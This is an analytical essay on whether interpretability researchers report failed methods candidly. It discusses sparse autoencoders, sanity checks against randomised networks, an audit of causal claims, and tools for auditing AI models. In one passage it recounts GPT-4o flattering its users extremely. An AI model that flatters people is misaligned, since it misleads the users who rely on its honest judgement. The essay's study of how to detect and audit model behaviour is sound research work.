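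Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who helped create *AxBench*, thinks interpretability researchers worry about their methods and minor setbacks more than researchers in any other field of AI. He contrasts them with researchers in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. According to some reports, supposed breakthroughs there came from test questions leaking into the training data, yet nobody declared the field in crisis. Potts thinks interpretability researchers worry because they are still working out their goals. He doesn't accept that their field is in worse shape than the others.

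In August 2025, Goodfire and Anthropic held a meeting on the next five years of interpretability and invited participants to contribute short papers. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answered most of the sceptics' arguments but conceded that he had no success story in AI safety to point to. When GPT-4o began flattering its users extremely, people noticed from its behaviour. OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the model's training and its standing instructions, and as far as the public knows, analysis of the model's internals neither revealed the problem in advance nor helped to fix it. Potts added that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. He would fund interpretability as a long-term investment, for when such tests stopped working.

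Still, Potts's comparison between fields is an impression, and researchers can worry about a method without publishing its failures. He also works on causal methods that compete with SAEs, so he lost little when SAEs declined.

The critic who thanked Nanda because "Most people pivot quietly" was almost certainly Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher. In the comment, the critic describes leaving interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 survey that Hendrycks led, and links to an essay Hendrycks co-wrote. Praise from a long-standing opponent counts for more than praise from a colleague. But if he is right about most people, Nanda's public change of mind was an exception, and most such changes go unrecorded.

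### Repeated excitement and disappointment

Much of the case for the pessimistic reading comes from *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025). The essay describes a decade in which one method after another caused excitement and then disappointed.

| Method | What looked promising | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation, which finds what activates a neuron in an image classifier | Some neurons seemed to respond to one thing, such as whiskers | Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and typical pictures are hard to read |
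| Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most | They highlighted what a person would have picked | They barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the model |
| Reading the sentences that most activate a neuron in BERT | The sentences shared a clear theme | The theme vanished with a different dataset |
| Circuit analysis of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters | Researchers found a group of components involved in one task | It took months, and the components did worse when the task's format changed slightly |
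| SAEs | Many people hailed them as a breakthrough | They lost to a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent |

If candour is selective, a team will find it easy to admit that a method failed once people are excited about the next one. People will also treat the failure as a problem with the old method, and it won't reduce their confidence in interpretability as a whole. In April 2025, a month after Google DeepMind's negative report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding AI models before they become overwhelmingly powerful. He may well have had good reasons for optimism, and another company's bad result with one method didn't oblige him to abandon it. But we would also expect such optimism if nobody ever counted the failures together.

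Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". Their five examples can't establish that, because they chose them to illustrate disappointment. Their essay also recommends representation engineering, a rival approach that Hendrycks helped develop. Potts lists results that suggest otherwise, including a method for explaining image classifiers that led to a state-of-the-art classifier in 2013. Another is the discovery of "induction heads", parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns, which helped researchers design better models of another type. One of Hendrycks and Hiscott's own examples also supports the view that the field is healthy, since the DeepMind researchers who analysed Chinchilla reported the weakness in the same paper as the discovery.

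In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues remarked on how few negative results had been reported for SAEs on practical tasks. They knew of only two, one about separating geographical facts and one about removing knowledge of biological weapons. In the same passage they listed only three studies in which SAEs had helped with such a task, each built around a single example, and they later mentioned two favourable results on probing. Two negative results out of seven is a reasonable share for such a short, informal list. Successes were nearly as scarce as failures, so the lack of negative results seems to reflect mainly a shortage of practical tests, rather than unpublished failures.

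In August 2024 Potts warned that researchers were converging on SAEs without a record of success to justify the choice. He recalls that most negative evaluations had little influence until prominent insiders began saying similar things, and that opinion then changed abruptly. *AxBench*, which he co-wrote, was one of those evaluations, so he has a grievance. If he is right, readers are partly at fault, because they largely ignored evidence from outsiders and then overreacted when insiders confirmed it. Trusting insiders' admissions more than experiments also lets insiders decide when a failure gets attention.

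### Honest researchers and weak tests

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. The scanner divides a brain into thousands of small volumes, and if researchers test each one without correcting for the number of tests, some will seem to respond by chance.

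*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar failures from interpretability. Saliency maps, probes, SAEs and methods for finding circuits can all give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In one demonstration, a probe on a randomly initialised BERT judged whether film reviews were positive with better than chance accuracy. The probe could do this because even a random network passes on some information about which words it received, and a word like "awful" suggests a negative review.

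The obvious remedy is to apply the same method to randomised copies of the network. If training made no difference, the trained network would score higher than all of 20 randomised copies only one time in 21, or just under 5 per cent of the time. Several versions of this check take very little compute, because researchers don't have to retrain the model.

Several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, which is a harder problem. For example, a network may have two pathways that can each produce the same answer. If researchers switch one off and the answer stays the same, they may wrongly conclude that the pathway did nothing. Switching off both pathways might help, but repeating the experiment on more prompts won't.

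Negative reports need these checks too. If a probe on a randomised copy of Gemma separated harmful prompts from harmless ones nearly as well as a probe on the real Gemma, the harmful-intent test would mostly have measured how well each method spots telltale words. SAEs would still have done worse, but that result would be weaker evidence about what Gemma had learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues more generally that usefulness tests can mislead without a randomised comparison. It exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses, which is what the Google DeepMind team still recommends SAEs for.

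### An audit of causal claims

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for weak standards in published papers. Activation patching is the clearest example of their complaint. Researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and watch whether the answer changes. If it does, they often conclude that they have found the part of the model responsible. But in 2024 Makelov and others, including Nanda, found that patching can change the answer by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, in which case the researchers measure a real effect but draw the wrong conclusion about how the model works.

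To draw the right conclusion from patching, researchers have to assume that it did not activate a dormant pathway. Lin and Liu call this an identification assumption, a condition that must hold for a measured effect to support a particular causal claim. Economists usually state such assumptions openly, and Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same.

They examined ten papers published in 2023 and 2024, including *Towards Monosemanticity* and Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet.

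| Question about each paper | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the abstract make an explicit causal claim and give its basis? | 0 | – | 10 |
| Does the main text have a section on identification assumptions? | 0 | 6 discuss some | 4 |
| Does the paper include a test that could refute the causal claim? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Does it offer a good score as causal support without stating the assumptions? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

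The two papers that separated scores from assumptions were both critiques of existing methods, and one was Makelov's. That fits the idea that researchers apply high standards mainly when they set out to find fault.

The audit's counts of zero are weaker evidence than they appear. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. The lack of a dedicated section also doesn't mean that a paper ignored its assumptions, since six of the papers discussed some assumptions elsewhere. Lin and Liu also make at least one factual error, placing the latents of Bricken and colleagues in GPT-2 when they came from a much smaller, single-layer model.

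They then had two people code 30 papers using only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue. They report that none of the 30 has a dedicated section and treat this as their most robust finding. It can't be their most robust finding, because an abstract doesn't show which sections a paper contains.

The two coders also often disagreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. They gave the same answer for 57 per cent of papers, and the published figures imply that they would have agreed on about 42 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible. Here it is (0.57 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or about 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement. Depending on how the coders settled their disagreements, between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers offered a score in place of assumptions.

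Lin and Liu acknowledge that these numbers can't be taken as the rate of bad practice in the field. But their complaint is sound, and it fits CHIVE's finding that its tools almost never linked a cause to its effect.

### Did people read the failures too widely?

Some researchers think people have applied the negative results on SAEs to work those results didn't cover. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) defends the attempt to understand neural networks completely and calls reports of its death "greatly exaggerated". Gao works at OpenAI and led the SAE experiment on GPT-4, so he knows the method's limits well.

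He has a point about how the news spread. Hendrycks and Hiscott open their essay by saying that Google DeepMind had lowered the priority of mechanistic interpretability, the whole effort to reverse-engineer models. In March 2025 the team had said this only about fundamental research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). By December it had given up on complete reverse-engineering, but for additional reasons, such as models compensating when researchers disable one of their parts. Even then, the team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that ambitious work was one bet among several and shouldn't stop.

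Gao's evidence of progress is about circuits, the sets of components that carry out a particular behaviour. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Their circuit had over two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words) with 64 channels each, more than 1,500 in total. Gao's team now explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in models that it trains from scratch to be easy to understand. Gao predicts that the technique will extend to existing models.

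Google DeepMind's team would ask what such a circuit lets anyone do. It wants ambitious work judged by results on practical tasks, and its own research to pay off within about ten years. Gao thinks that fully understanding a small model would teach researchers how to understand a larger one, even if the small model is useless in itself. The negative reports on SAEs can't settle this disagreement, since neither side's argument depends on SAEs. One commenter told Gao that full understanding was unattainable because no human could hold all the detail of an AI system in mind, but still wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue.

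The pragmatic side has critics too. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects to measuring progress on practical tasks and warns that a tool that puts a model's activations into words can describe thoughts the model didn't have. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a middle position and argues that Gao's and Nanda's views are both incomplete.

Gao, who is still pursuing the research he criticises, also makes an admission that doesn't fit the selective reading. He writes that the strongest tests researchers can devise give every existing interpretability technique a score of exactly zero, so they use weaker ones. He blames incentives, because a researcher who spends a year meeting a stricter standard ends up with a circuit that looks no more impressive than an older one. This is a good explanation for how honest researchers could keep relying on weak tests. Nanda commented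 on a draft of the essay, so the two camps had some exchange before publication.

### Checking the readings against the record

The three readings lead us to expect different things.

| What to check | If the field is healthy | If candour is selective | If standards are weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports failures | Many teams, including developers | A few secure teams | Anyone who runs a better test |
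| When | Soon after the first serious test | Once a team is already moving on | Whenever a stricter test arrives, often late |
| About which claims | All kinds, including claims about released models | Mostly research tools | Claims that looked well supported |
| Later papers | Use stronger baselines | Praise a new method on easy tests | Use stronger baselines only after an embarrassment |

Developers do report failures, but a small group writes many of the reports. Nanda co-wrote the two 2025 reports on SAE probes, Makelov's critique of patching, and the paper in which Leask and colleagues found that about a third of a larger SAE's latents were missing from a smaller one. Marks co-wrote AuditBench and CHIVE. Rivals and outsiders have also reported failures, in papers such as *AxBench* and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Without Nanda, Marks and their collaborators, the field's reputation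 for self-criticism would depend largely on critics who had never championed the methods.

The evidence from timing is mixed. Google DeepMind reported on SAEs when it already had other plans. CHIVE is much harder to reconcile with selective candour, because Anthropic had introduced one of the tested tools only three months earlier and showed no sign of dropping it.

The strongest evidence for the pessimistic reading is which claims people correct. Nearly all the reported failures concern research tasks. CHIVE included a warning about the claims in system cards, but no developer appears to have publicly withdrawn a specific interpretability finding about a model it had released. Perhaps none of those findings was wrong, though CHIVE gives some reason to doubt that.

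Baselines have improved, at least in prominent papers. AuditBench and CHIVE both tested their tools against a simpler method. By June 2026 a paper had replied to *AxBench*, claiming that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering, so defenders of SAEs have accepted the kind of test on which SAEs did poorly. This looks like a field learning from its mistakes, though a handful of well-known papers may not be typical. Lin and Liu's ten papers can't show whether the improvement is widespread, because they all predate the Google DeepMind report.

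### What a usable count would record

Nobody seems to have counted how many interpretability methods fail a practical test. Collecting negative reports would miss the methods that developers quietly dropped, so it would be better to list every method introduced in a given year and follow each for several years. The table codes two known cases as an example.

| What to record | SAEs, in the Google DeepMind report | Natural-language autoencoder, in CHIVE |
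|---|---|---|
| Time from the method's best-known paper to the report | 17 months | 3 months |
| Did its developers report the failure? | Yes, for the SAEs tested | Yes, three of four authors |
| Had the team begun to move on? | Partly | No sign of it |
| Simplest strong comparison | Linear probe | Reading the transcript |
| Did the failure affect claims about released models? | No | Yes, as a general warning |
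| Has a developer corrected any such claim? | Does not apply | None known |

The coders would have to read whole papers, and at least two should code each one, since Lin and Liu's coders agreed poorly on abstracts. They would also need to agree beforehand on what counts as "moving on", the entry most open to argument.

Even a careful count of this kind would miss tests that nobody wrote up, which only the organisations that ran them could disclose. Anthropic's Fellows Program would be a convenient place to start, because its projects begin in known cohorts and each is supposed to end in a public output. For each cohort, Anthropic could state how many projects compared an interpretability method with a simpler one, how many found that the interpretability method did worse, and how many of those results were published.
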